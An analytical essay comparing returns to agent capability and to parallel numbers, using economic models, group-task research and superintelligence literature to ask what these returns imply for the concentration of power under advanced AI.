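# A few highly capable agents or many ordinary ones: returns to capability and to parallel effort, and what they imply for power under advanced AI

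## More agents or better agents: the terms of the question

A research budget can pay for a few excellent researchers or many average ones. Economists treat this as a trade-off between the quality and quantity of labour, and it comes up wherever several workers share a goal. Eeckhout and Kircher (2018), in *Assortative matching with large firms*, give the example of an electronics retailer, which can hire experienced shop assistants who know most of the products or cheaper ones who can help only with basic features. An AI company faces the same choice when it decides between running its strongest model and running many copies of a weaker one. The better choice depends on the work, because doubling the number of workers usually less than doubles the output, and the size of the shortfall varies greatly between kinds of work.

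The question matters for power because advanced AI could supply a few extremely capable systems or very many ordinary ones. If no number of ordinary agents can make up for a gap in capability, the owner of the best system may outmatch everyone else combined. If enough of them can, the advantage goes to whoever can field the most agents, whether a coalition of weaker actors or one owner of a great deal of computing power.

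Researchers' pay shows how much AI companies will spend on one highly capable person rather than many ordinary ones. According to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about the contest for AI talent on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, a handful of people at each leading Chinese company have pay packages above 100 million yuan a year, while an ordinary front-line researcher earns 2 to 3 million. One star costs at least as much as 33 to 50 ordinary researchers. Part of what companies buy is a rival's "recipe", the unwritten knowledge of data mixtures, model sizes and training tricks that a researcher carries from one employer to the next, so the pay gap doesn't prove that a star does the work of forty people. A full training experiment can also cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, so a researcher who avoids one mistaken experiment may save more than several ordinary salaries.

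### Three curves

An agent is any person or running copy of an AI model that can carry out a task. Capability is how well a single agent performs, not how many agents there are or how fast they run. Parallel effort is work that several agents do at the same time toward one goal.

Economists compare the returns to each using elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far AI can speed up AI research, notes that when output is a power of the input, Y = X^a, the elasticity equals a at every scale. Returns are sublinear when the elasticity is below one. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input raises output by about 41 percent, and doubling output takes four times the input.

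"Diminishing returns" can refer to three curves here, and it is a mistake to treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

One curve plots output against the number of agents, and its elasticity, written λ, measures the returns to parallel effort. There are good reasons to expect λ to be below one in research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can get at least twice the goods by repeating the same process, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Ordinary production also has diminishing returns when one input stays fixed. In Eeckhout and Kircher's model, that input is the manager's time, so each extra worker gets less supervision and adds less than the one before.

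Another curve plots output against the capability of each agent, holding the number of agents fixed, and has elasticity κ. The remaining curve plots capability against the money or computing used to achieve it. If an agent of capability q requires q^γ units of money or computing, capability rises more slowly than that input when γ is above one.

A sublinear curve for numbers favours capability, since extra agents add less and less. Sublinearity in either of the other two curves favours numbers, since better agents then add less than their improvement would suggest, or the improvement costs too much. Suppose an AI company spends ten times as much on training and gets a model that is only slightly better. Capability has then risen little for the money spent, but the slightly better model might still accomplish a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues keep these links separate for the same reason,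 with one elasticity for how research effort responds to AI capability and others for how capability responds to better algorithms and to training compute.

### A simple model

One formula puts the first two curves together:

Y = q^κ · n^λ

Here Y is output, n the number of agents and q the capability of each, with an ordinary agent at q = 1. A single agent k times as capable as an ordinary one produces k^κ. A group of n ordinary agents produces n^λ. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the exchange rate, the number of ordinary agents needed to match the better one:

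n = k^(κ/λ)

With κ = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 10, one agent ten times as capable is equivalent to 10², or 100, ordinary agents. The value of 0.5 is illustrative, not measured. The exchange rate is very sensitive to λ. It falls to about 18 at λ = 0.8 and rises to 10,000 at λ = 0.25.

Whether the better agent is worth buying depends on its price. With a budget B and a price of q^γ per agent, the buyer can afford n = B/q^γ agents. Substituting this into the formula gives

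Y = B^λ · q^(κ − γλ)

so a fixed budget is better spent on capability when κ exceeds γλ, and on numbers when it falls short. Keep κ = 1 and λ = 0.5, and compare one agent of capability 10 with the ordinary agents that the same money would buy:

| γ | γλ | Price of the better agent, in ordinary agents | Output of the better agent | Output of the ordinary agents | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
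| 1.5 | 0.75 | about 32 | 10 | about 5.6 | capability |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | neither |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 10 | about 32 | numbers |

The middle row is the break-even case, where the price of the better agent equals its exchange rate. For the Chinese salaries, the same κ and λ imply that a researcher paid forty times the ordinary wage must be a little over six times as capable to be worth the salary, because the square of 6.3 is about 40. If λ were 1, so that output grew in proportion to the number of researchers, that researcher would have to be forty times as capable.

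With constant exponents, the best choice in the model is always either one agent as good as the whole budget can buy or as many of the cheapest agents as possible. Real employers mostly choose something in between, partly because the exponents change with scale and partly because prices aren't fixed. Gola and Tang (2026), in *Sorting along Business Cycles*, model an economy in which firms choose both the skill and the number of their workers while competition sets wages. When the gains from skill outweigh the gains from headcount, firms bid so hard for skilled people that, for a given amount of capital, the most productive firms shrink to "a small team of elite workers". The price of capability in such a market depends partly on κ and λ, so a researcher who is obviously worth forty ordinary ones will soon cost about as much as all forty.

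Unlike employees, AI agents can be copied, which the cost term q^γ does not reflect. A company pays to train a model once and can then run many copies with the same abilities, paying only for the computing each copy uses, so the training cost per agent falls as the number of copies grows. An organisation with enough hardware may therefore not have to choose between more agents and better ones, because a better model improves every copy. The trade-off returns only where training and running copies compete for computing, or where the better model costs more to run.

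### Where the model fails

We can count agents and measure money in dollars, but capability has no natural unit, so "ten times as capable" has no agreed meaning. Cunningham and colleagues call AI capability notoriously difficult to measure and describe both common measures as flawed: METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long its tasks would take a skilled person, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In calibrating their model, they express the return to capability as the percentage gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index. Turning that figure into an elasticity requires choosing how to convert index points into percentage changes in capability.

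The choice of unit affects some conclusions but not others. Suppose one analyst measures capability by q and another by its square root. The second analyst will find κ and γ both twice as large as the first does. The analysts will disagree about whether output is sublinear in capability, and about whether an agent is ten times or three times as good as another. They will still agree on the budget condition, because κ > γλ is equivalent to κ/γ > λ, and κ/γ doesn't depend on the unit. This ratio is the elasticity of output with respect to money spent on making each agent better. They will also agree on how many ordinary agents match a particular better one. Claims about money and headcount are therefore more reliable than claims about multiples of intelligence.

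The formula's other weakness is harder to repair. Because k^(κ/λ) is finite for any k, the formula assumes that some number of ordinary agents always suffices, which excludes the argument that no number would be enough for certain problems. It also implies that a large enough group can finish any amount of research in any amount of time, however short. Trammell finds the same assumption in the standard models of economic growth and calls it implausible because the tools available at a given moment, including the means of dividing up work and recombining the results, limit how much research effort anyone can use productively at once. A power law may describe teams of ten and of a thousand quite well but be badly wrong for a team of a million.

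### How a task combines the work

Much of the variation in λ comes from how a task turns individual contributions into a group result. The psychologist Ivan Steiner developed the standard classification of tasks on this basis. Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often confused what groups accomplish with what they could accomplish. In the resulting model, as Jorgensen (1973) gives it in *Group Size*, actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process losses, which come from poor coordination and low motivation. Potential productivity depends on the members' abilities and the type of task.

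In an additive task, the group's output is the sum of its members' contributions, as when several people gather ideas for a list and strike out the repeats. In a disjunctive task, the group does as well as its best member. *The Insensitive Ruins It All*, a study of collective intelligence in groups, gives the example of a team working on a mathematical problem. In a conjunctive task, the group does only as well as its weakest member, and the same study gives the example of mountaineers, who can climb only as fast as the slowest of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, apply this classification to teams of AI agents and write the three types as a sum, a maximum and a minimum.

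These formulas give very different exchange rates. In an additive task with no repeats, λ is 1, and an agent ten times as productive as the others is worth exactly ten of them.

When a group's result depends on its best member, each extra agent adds another chance of success. If each agent independently solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Ten agents with a 10 percent chance each reach about 65 percent, and it takes 22 of them to match one agent with a 90 percent chance. These figures are upper limits, because agents who share blind spots fail together and somebody has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. If p is zero, the formula gives zero for every n, a case that the power law leaves out. The group cannot solve a problem that is beyond each of its members, at least while they only make separate attempts at it.

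When a group's success depends on its weakest member, adding members can make the outcome worse. Suppose a job has ten links, each handled by a different agent, and fails if any link fails. Agents who are each 90 percent reliable complete it about 35 percent of the time, while agents who are each 99 percent reliable complete it about 90 percent of the time. Adding an eleventh link only lowers the odds of success, so money should go to making the agents more capable, starting with the weakest.

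Fortuna and Bertalanič stress that their mapping describes the rule for combining contributions, and an organiser can often change that rule, so the task alone does not fix the type. Ten programmers who each try to fix the same bug form a disjunctive team, but they would form a conjunctive one if each wrote one component of a new program that needs every component to work.

Broad task types are also rather poor predictors of how real groups perform. In *The Task Space*, 1,231 people worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 different tasks. Interacting groups beat the average of the same number of people working separately on 19 of the tasks, but beat the best of those people on only 5. Groups outdid the best individual at constructing words but not at writing advertisements, though a well-known typology classes both as generating ideas. That typology is not Steiner's, but the result suggests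 that λ can't be reliably inferred from a task's category.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Discussions of advanced AI often use a different division, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, in the definition the EA Forum quotes, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster or better at the tasks humans can do.

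Collective superintelligence corresponds to a large n in the model, and quality to a high q. Speed corresponds to neither, but it is easy to confuse with numbers because one agent at ten times the speed does as much work per hour as ten agents. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. A fast agent also doesn't have to divide the task or explain anything to colleagues. The guide concludes that a speed superintelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective one at nearly everything, with a possible exception for groups that benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches. It also encounters a problem of units,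 because there is no obvious way to multiply quality as there is with speed and headcount.

Existing organisations fall short of Bostrom's threshold. His earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, even though they perform tasks that no individual human can. This matters for the case where p is zero. No single person could design and build an airliner, but a company can, because the work splits into parts that individuals can do. The idea of quality superintelligence concerns problems that do not split in this way. Bostrom explained it by comparing humans with other animals. A large troop of chimpanzees, for example, is no more able to learn algebra than a small one. But Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually give rise to the others, so a large group of lesser minds might solve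 such problems indirectly, by building a better mind to work on them.

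## The view that a few exceptional agents can outdo any number of ordinary ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that in AI research no number of copies of a weak AI model could replace a stronger model or a human expert. Economic models of research usually imply the opposite. They count a good researcher for more than an average one but add all contributions into a single total, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. The power law in the previous section makes the same assumption. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible.

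The example is weaker as a claim about people than it looks, because a million students would include some with exceptional talent, and students learn. After ten years, a few of them might be doing research as good as Radford's. While an AI model stays fixed, its copies are all equally talented and do not learn, so the example works better for the AI systems it is meant to illustrate than for students.

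### Thresholds

A thousand people who know no Japanese cannot translate a Japanese poem by each making a guess and then voting. If parts of AI research are like this, a weak model could run on every computer in the world and still not complete them.

Tadepalli's own model has a threshold of this kind. Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, and assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Extra copies finish the feasible tasks sooner but don't help with the rest. Within a single task, however, Tadepalli still assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable, and admits that the original criticism still applies there. So if Radford does the same tasks as the students, only much better, enough students could replace Radford even in Tadepalli's model.

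The cutoff is also less sharp than it sounds. Tadepalli justifies it by assuming that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each unit of task time. The probability of success then declines smoothly as tasks get longer, and the "threshold" is the length at which it falls below some chosen level. The weaker agent would still sometimes complete tasks slightly past the threshold, so repeated attempts would help. Adding more agents would be useless only if the chance of success were zero or so small that success would take an impractical number of attempts.

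### Errors in long chains

Long tasks can make the chance that small. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and errors occur independently, an agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step finishes the job with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. An agent that is 90 percent reliable finishes with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. The weaker agent needs roughly 17,000 independent tries for a 37 percent chance of at least one success, and somebody must then pick out the successful try.

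This exchange rate depends heavily on the length of the job. Six tries are enough to match the better agent on a 10-step job, but a 200-step job takes about 200 million. Some number of tries is always enough in principle, but as jobs get longer it soon exceeds what any organisation could pay for.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of how language models carry out long tasks, applies the same arithmetic to the length of job an agent can finish. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of six or seven steps. At 99 percent the job can have 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent about 690. Each gain in accuracy makes the feasible job about ten times as long, but someone who looked only at single steps would see a gain of nine points followed by a gain of less than one, and might conclude that progress was running out.

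Small advantages also accumulate in contests. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating with that of a leading 2016 chess program. The ratings imply that the program would win about 94 percent of single games but 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The essay suggests that intellectual careers may turn out so unequally because advantages multiply. If a scientist's output is the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity, someone modestly better at each will produce far more.

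All these calculations assume that errors are independent, and real errors often aren't. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding of errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. In practice, runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that language models' accuracy changes during a task and that the models may correct their own mistakes.

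This could greatly reduce the exchange rate. Suppose one in ten of the weaker agent's runs is flawless and all its errors fall in the other nine. Its average reliability per step can still be 90 percent, but it now needs only five tries to match the stronger agent, instead of 17,000. To work out how many weak agents can replace a strong one, we therefore need to know how the errors cluster as well as their average rate.

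### Problems that must fit in one mind

*Complexity no Bar to AI* imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. The ant could perhaps work out what human civilisation is about, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. No such ant has existed, and it is unclear how anyone would set one up to use its notes well.

A toy calculation shows how this limit might affect a group. Suppose 1,000 facts bear on a problem, each ordinary agent can hold ten of them in mind at once, and the solution comes from seeing how certain facts fit together. Nobody knows in advance which facts matter. If the solution connects two facts, the group needs at least 11,100 agents for every pair to be in somebody's mind. The minimum rises to about 1.4 million agents if the solution connects three facts and 33 billion if it connects five. If it connects eleven, no group of these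 agents is large enough, because none of them can hold eleven facts at once, whereas one agent that could hold all 1,000 would have all the relevant facts in mind.

Real groups do better than this because people summarise. A mathematician can use a theorem without remembering its proof, and an engineer can use a component without knowing how its designer arrived at it. Each summary replaces many facts with one, which leaves room for others. The limit still applies where no short summary preserves what the next person needs, which may happen early in a new field, before anyone has found the right concepts.

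### Production in which qualities multiply

Economists have a formal model of work in which one bad part ruins the whole. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the component whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Writing m for the number of tasks and leaving out capital, expected output is

Y = m · B · q₁ · q₂ · … · q_m

where B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Because the qualities multiply, halving them in just two tasks cuts output by 75 percent, however well everyone else works.

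The model supports the case for excellent teams more than the case for lone geniuses. Replacing a worker who performs at 90 percent with a perfect one raises output by about 11 percent, however skilled the other workers are, but that gain is worth more in a good team than in a bad one. Firms with good staff therefore bid the most for more good staff, and workers of similar skill end up together. An AI company could assemble an excellent team by running copies of its best model at every step.

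Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace a good one within a single production chain, so his model cannot establish that greater numbers fail to make up for lower skill. A firm in the model can still repeat the whole process as often as it likes, so many careless bicycle makers can produce more working bicycles than a few careful ones.

Kremer's evidence about output fits either view. A study of early twentieth-century textile mills found that one New England worker did as much as 1.5 British workers, 2.3 German ones or nearly six Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese ones on the same equipment. The gap is striking, but it also means that only about six of the least productive workers could match one New England worker. Kremer adds that whether output rises more or less than proportionally with the skill of the whole workforce is an empirical question, and that the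 answer varies by industry.

Pay in the model exaggerates differences between individuals. With ten tasks and no capital, a 99 percent worker earns about 2.6 times as much as a 90 percent worker, though replacing one with the other on a given team changes output by only 10 percent. The rest of the gap exists because the better worker also has better colleagues. Kremer gives the example of secretaries, who earn more at investment banks and major law firms than at retail banks and local law offices.

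*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. In the paper's model, a firm may give an AI system a step that a human would do better, because the step belongs to a longer chain that the AI can run without a break. The value of AI then doesn't rise steadily with its quality, so a firm could improve its AI and see little benefit at first.

### Superstars

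High pay is the most visible sign that markets value exceptional people. *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, is the classic explanation of why the best performers earn so much more than the second best when most of the audience can barely tell them apart. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* summarises the theory in two main parts. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, so hearing several mediocre singers doesn't make up for missing a great one. Second, technology such as recording lets one performer serve a huge audience at once.

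People's pay can differ enormously even when their output is nearly the same. Suppose a million listeners each value the best singer's recording at $10.10 and the runner-up's at $10. If the prices are equal, everyone buys the best singer's recording and the runner-up sells nothing. The ratio of their incomes is infinite, yet if the best singer retired, the listeners would lose only about 1 percent of the value of their music.

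*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a model of why some countries are much richer than others, combines this effect with Kremer's. A problem anywhere in the production chain can reduce output substantially because inputs depend on each other. Superstars do raise output in this model, since consumers switch easily between finished products and move to whoever produces best. The economy's output therefore depends disproportionately on its most productive producers. The same can happen in research. A training method that saves 1 percent is worth $10 million to a company that spends $1 billion on training, and once the company has it, a thousand slightly worse methods add nothing.

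Later economists have questioned how much we can infer from high pay, even about talent. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, finds that a few sellers can take most of a market's earnings without Rosen's conditions, and that small differences in quality may not produce large differences in pay. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and mediocrities*, argues that firms keep too many workers of known but mediocre ability and try out too few novices. As a result, firms discover few great talents, and those few can command high pay even if talent isn't scarce. The pay packages of Chinese AI researchers could reflect any of these effects.

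### Brains and the number of scientists

The best-known argument for this view in discussions of AI comes from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which is about how much a mind gains by investing in its own improvement. Part of the argument concerns human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' and use roughly a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought our ancestors little benefit, their brains could have shrunk to save energy each time they became more efficient. Brains grew instead, so improvements in how the brain worked must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

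Yudkowsky also finds no sign that each improvement took much longer than the last. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up, but one species dominates. Yudkowsky draws the same conclusion from differences among humans, since the mathematician John von Neumann far exceeded the average person's scientific productivity without a brain even twice the normal size.

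This evidence concerns what it takes to produce capability and what capability achieves, but it includes no estimate of λ, the returns to numbers. Numbers also confound the comparison with chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can pass on what they learn, so some of the credit for landing on the Moon belongs to population and writing rather than to better brains. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would still probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. That is persuasive about chimpanzees, but it is much harder to say whether there is another such threshold above the human level. Yudkowsky's main argument that there is one is that it would be surprising if a species as young as ours had already crossed them all.

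Yudkowsky judges that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown vastly, and concludes that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with people. This is an impression, and he admits to a distant grasp of most fields. Even if it is right, the lack of faster change has several possible causes. Problems may have become harder, or discoveries may have to wait for earlier ones, and in both cases extra geniuses would run into some of the same difficulty. Yudkowsky favours explanations that blame how humans organise science, such as universities that know how to produce PhDs but not good scientists.

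A more concrete example is the chess game Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team in 1999. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said that no game had ever taken so much effort. Yudkowsky notes that the team played far above the level of its best individual members, so numbers helped a great deal even though they weren't enough to win. The example is weaker still because, according to a later footnote, Kasparov was reading the team's discussion forum during the game, while the team couldn't see his thinking.

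Yudkowsky's explanation of the result is that the World Team's members could share their analysis only in words. AI systems could copy their best player's skills to all the others, and might pass on whole states of mind, so he expects them to scale better than people. The argument thus favours a capable AI against a large human population, but it gives much less reason to expect that AI to beat a large population of weaker AIs, which could also copy skills easily.

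### What can rescue the weaker group

The earlier figure of 17,000 tries applies when nobody checks the work until all 100 steps are finished. If someone can check it along the way, the weaker agents need to repeat only the part that failed. The figures below show how many 90 percent agents must attempt each stretch of work between checks to match one 99 percent agent, assuming perfect checks and independent errors.

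| Checks on the work | Weaker agents needed |
|---|---|
| after every step | 2 |
| every 10 steps | 6 |
| every 50 steps | 180 |
| only at the end | about 17,000 |

Small steps and checks that take little effort therefore remove almost all of the better agent's advantage in this example. Stronger agents need them too. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, reports that larger language models are more accurate at individual steps, but their errors still compound, and they perform stably only if the task is divided. Kremer allows for similar remedies. Workers who can detect mistakes between stages avoid wasting effort on defective items, and an airline's second pilot can take over if the first one fails.

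When nobody can check a step, the group can vote on it. If five independent agents are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. On yes-or-no questions, voting lowers accuracy when each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the five is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 32 percent of the time.

Both remedies depend on the agents making different mistakes. Suppose half of the weaker agent's errors come from a misconception that every copy shares. Then all copies fail on the same 5 percent of steps, and their chance of completing 100 steps is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so no number of copies can match the stronger agent's 37 percent. Copies of a single AI model are especially likely to share misconceptions because they all had the same training.

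A faulty check is just as damaging when correct answers are rare. If the only check comes at the end and lets through one wrong answer in a thousand, about 97 percent of the answers it accepts from the 90 percent agents will be wrong. With the 99 percent agent, more than 99 percent of the answers accepted by the same check will be right.

The weaker group therefore has the best chance in work such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check each line of a proof, or programming with thorough tests. Its chances are worst when an attempt can't be undone or the results take a long time to appear. A government cannot fight a war 17,000 times and keep the best result, and an investor may wait a decade to learn whether a strategy was sound. Dividing a problem among the group also fails when the hard part is finding the right way to divide it.

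AI research includes both kinds of work. First-year students could try thousands of small changes to a training program and keep those that improve its score. They would have much more trouble matching Radford at choosing ideas that can only be tested with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, because they could afford to test very few of their guesses.

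## The view that many ordinary agents, well organised, can outdo a few exceptional ones

States, firms and research fields achieve things that no individual could, however gifted, such as eradicating smallpox or landing people on the Moon. Some people expect the same of AI, because several systems working together should be able to do more than any one of them, however intelligent it is. On this view, the most powerful agents in a world with superintelligent AI would still be teams.

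This argument requires only that λ be above zero, but that gives a team an advantage only over one of its own members. A hundred superintelligent systems could easily outdo one superintelligent system even if a hundred ordinary agents couldn't. Ordinary agents can outdo a more capable one only if the way they work together makes up for the gap in ability.

The comparison with people is also open to objection, since people team up partly because they can't make themselves much cleverer. An AI could use its computing power to build a smarter successor instead of running copies of itself, and if that always worked better, it would have no reason to form a team. *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of how language models search for solutions, proves a related result for some search tasks. If several searchers share a fixed number of tries and keep the best result, they can't beat the best possible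 single search, because one searcher with all the tries could visit every point the group visited.

One reply is that training a model takes far more computing than running it, so an AI could devote 99 percent of its computing to a successor and still run many copies of itself on the rest. This is less convincing when the copies have a lot of work to do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, lists OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem among the results that current models reach only at a steep cost. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

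The other reply is that a single searcher takes ten times as long to make as many attempts as ten searchers working at once. In a war or a fast-moving market, a team that makes many good decisions may beat one agent that makes a few excellent ones, provided the decisions don't all depend on each other. Faster hardware for the single agent would narrow this gap.

### The best of many attempts

The simplest way to use a group is to have everyone attempt the same problem and keep the best result. Computer scientists call this best-of-n, and *Argus* (2026), a study of AI agents that research questions in parallel, lists it among the established ways of using extra computing power. If the quality of the attempts is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best one grows with the number of attempts as follows:

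| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A hundred ordinary agents can therefore match one agent whose typical attempt is 2.5 standard deviations better than theirs, a level that only about one ordinary attempt in 160 reaches. But the next hundredfold increase in numbers adds only 1.3 standard deviations, and it takes about 2 million ordinary agents to match one whose typical attempt is 5 standard deviations better.

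Many ordinary agents do much better when a rare attempt is worth vastly more than a typical one. Suppose that attempts worth twice as much are four times as rare, however high the value. Making a hundred times as many attempts then makes the best one about ten times as valuable, so λ stays at about 0.5. The search for a blockbuster drug may be like this, but small improvements to a well-optimised process probably aren't.

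The table also assumes that the attempts are independent. *Argus* notes that the gain is limited when agents retrieve overlapping evidence. If the quality of any two agents' attempts is correlated at 0.75, for example, the expected gain is half as large, and 10,000 agents do only as well as 23 independent ones. The agents still use as much computation when their work overlaps. In *Argus*, 64 searchers together read and wrote 64 times as much text as one, and the slowest of them largely determined how long the search took. To reduce the overlap, the system assigns each searcher a different gap in the evidence collected so far.

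### When to run projects in parallel

Military planners faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they had to decide how many competing designs to pay for. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation study, used a mathematical model to work out when the US Air Force should develop several designs at once. Parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design would be best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system. The Air Force could then run many projects through the cheap early stages and learn enough to choose among them before the expensive ones.

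A simplified example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the Air Force is choosing among several aircraft designs that look equally promising, but whose final costs will vary with a standard deviation of $100 million. Building a prototype of a design costs $15 million and reveals what that design would cost. A second prototype lowers the expected cost of the best design by $56 million. A third saves another $28 million and a fourth $18 million, but a fifth would save only $13 million, less than it costs to build, so the Air Force should stop at four. If the standard deviation were twice as large, it should build seven. If the only way to learn a design's cost were to develop the full system for a billion dollars, it should pick one design and develop only that.

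Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that it pays to support more approaches when the potential benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed. He also found it more profitable to run some projects at once and others later, after the first results were in, than to run them all at once, though going beyond two rounds added little. So a large group may do best to try many approaches, then try again with what it has learned.

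Agents can also work in sequence, each starting from the previous agent's solution. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, tested this against best-of-n in simulations and in experiments with people. Which method did better depended on the complexity of the problem and the individuals' skill.

### Specialists and the cost of coordinating them

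In best-of-n, every agent does the whole job. Most organisations instead split the job among their members, which can make a team more productive than the same people working separately. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) describes a model in which all workers start out identical and a product requires many different tasks. Someone working alone has to learn and perform all of them, while each worker in a team of n handles only 1/n of the tasks and has more time to become good at each.

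Output per worker then grows as n^θ, where θ depends on how much extra learning improves a worker's performance. The team's total output grows as n^(1+θ), so λ is above one. If θ is 0.2, ten specialists produce as much as nearly 16 people who each do everything.

Members of larger teams also have more reason to shirk, more opportunity to demand better terms by threatening to withhold their work, and more chances to misunderstand each other. Becker and Murphy therefore subtract from output per worker a coordination cost that rises with team size. The best team size is the one at which adding another specialist raises output per worker and this cost by the same amount.

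If θ stays at 0.2 and coordination lowers every worker's output by 0.5 percent of a lone worker's output for each member of the team, the best team has about 100 members. Each then produces about twice as much as a lone worker, after subtracting the coordination loss. Halving the loss per member raises the best size to about 240. Beyond the best size, an employer would do better to start a second team than to enlarge the first, if repeating the same work is useful.

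In Becker and Murphy's example, a paediatrician who treated only one disease would know more about it, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Most paediatricians therefore treat many diseases, while cancer and liver disease, which take much more knowledge to detect and treat, have their own specialists. As knowledge grows, specialising becomes more worthwhile. Probably no more than 15 percent of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent of American doctors when Becker and Murphy wrote.

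Specialisation is a strong reason why human teams beat human geniuses, because nobody has time to learn everything. The argument is weaker for AI, since one model can learn from texts in every field. Genewein and colleagues report that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial. The "specialists" are usually one general model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether deeper specialisation will matter more in future.

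### Diversity against ability

A group might also do well because its members think differently. The best-known argument for this is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, agents look for the highest point on a circle of 2,000 points with random heights. Each agent has three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12, and moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher point. When it gets stuck, the next agent continues from that point.

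In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Nine agents picked at random reached an average height of 94.8 out of 100, compared with 92.5 for the nine best individuals, and the random group did better 97.6 percent of the time. The best agents did worse because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine used steps of 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others had few new steps to try.

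Hong and Page also presented a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson considers trivial. She explains in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem assumes no agent always finds the best answer alone, and that whenever the group falls short of that answer, some agent in the pool can make progress. It also assumes that several copies of an agent do no better than one. Under these assumptions, a group big enough to include every kind of agent will always succeed, while a group of copies of the best agent will sometimes fail. The conclusion is true, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions.

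Thompson calls the assumption about copies artificial when applied to people. Ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, but ten people are unlikely to. The assumption is more realistic for copies of an AI model, though an organiser can tell each copy to paint a different wall.

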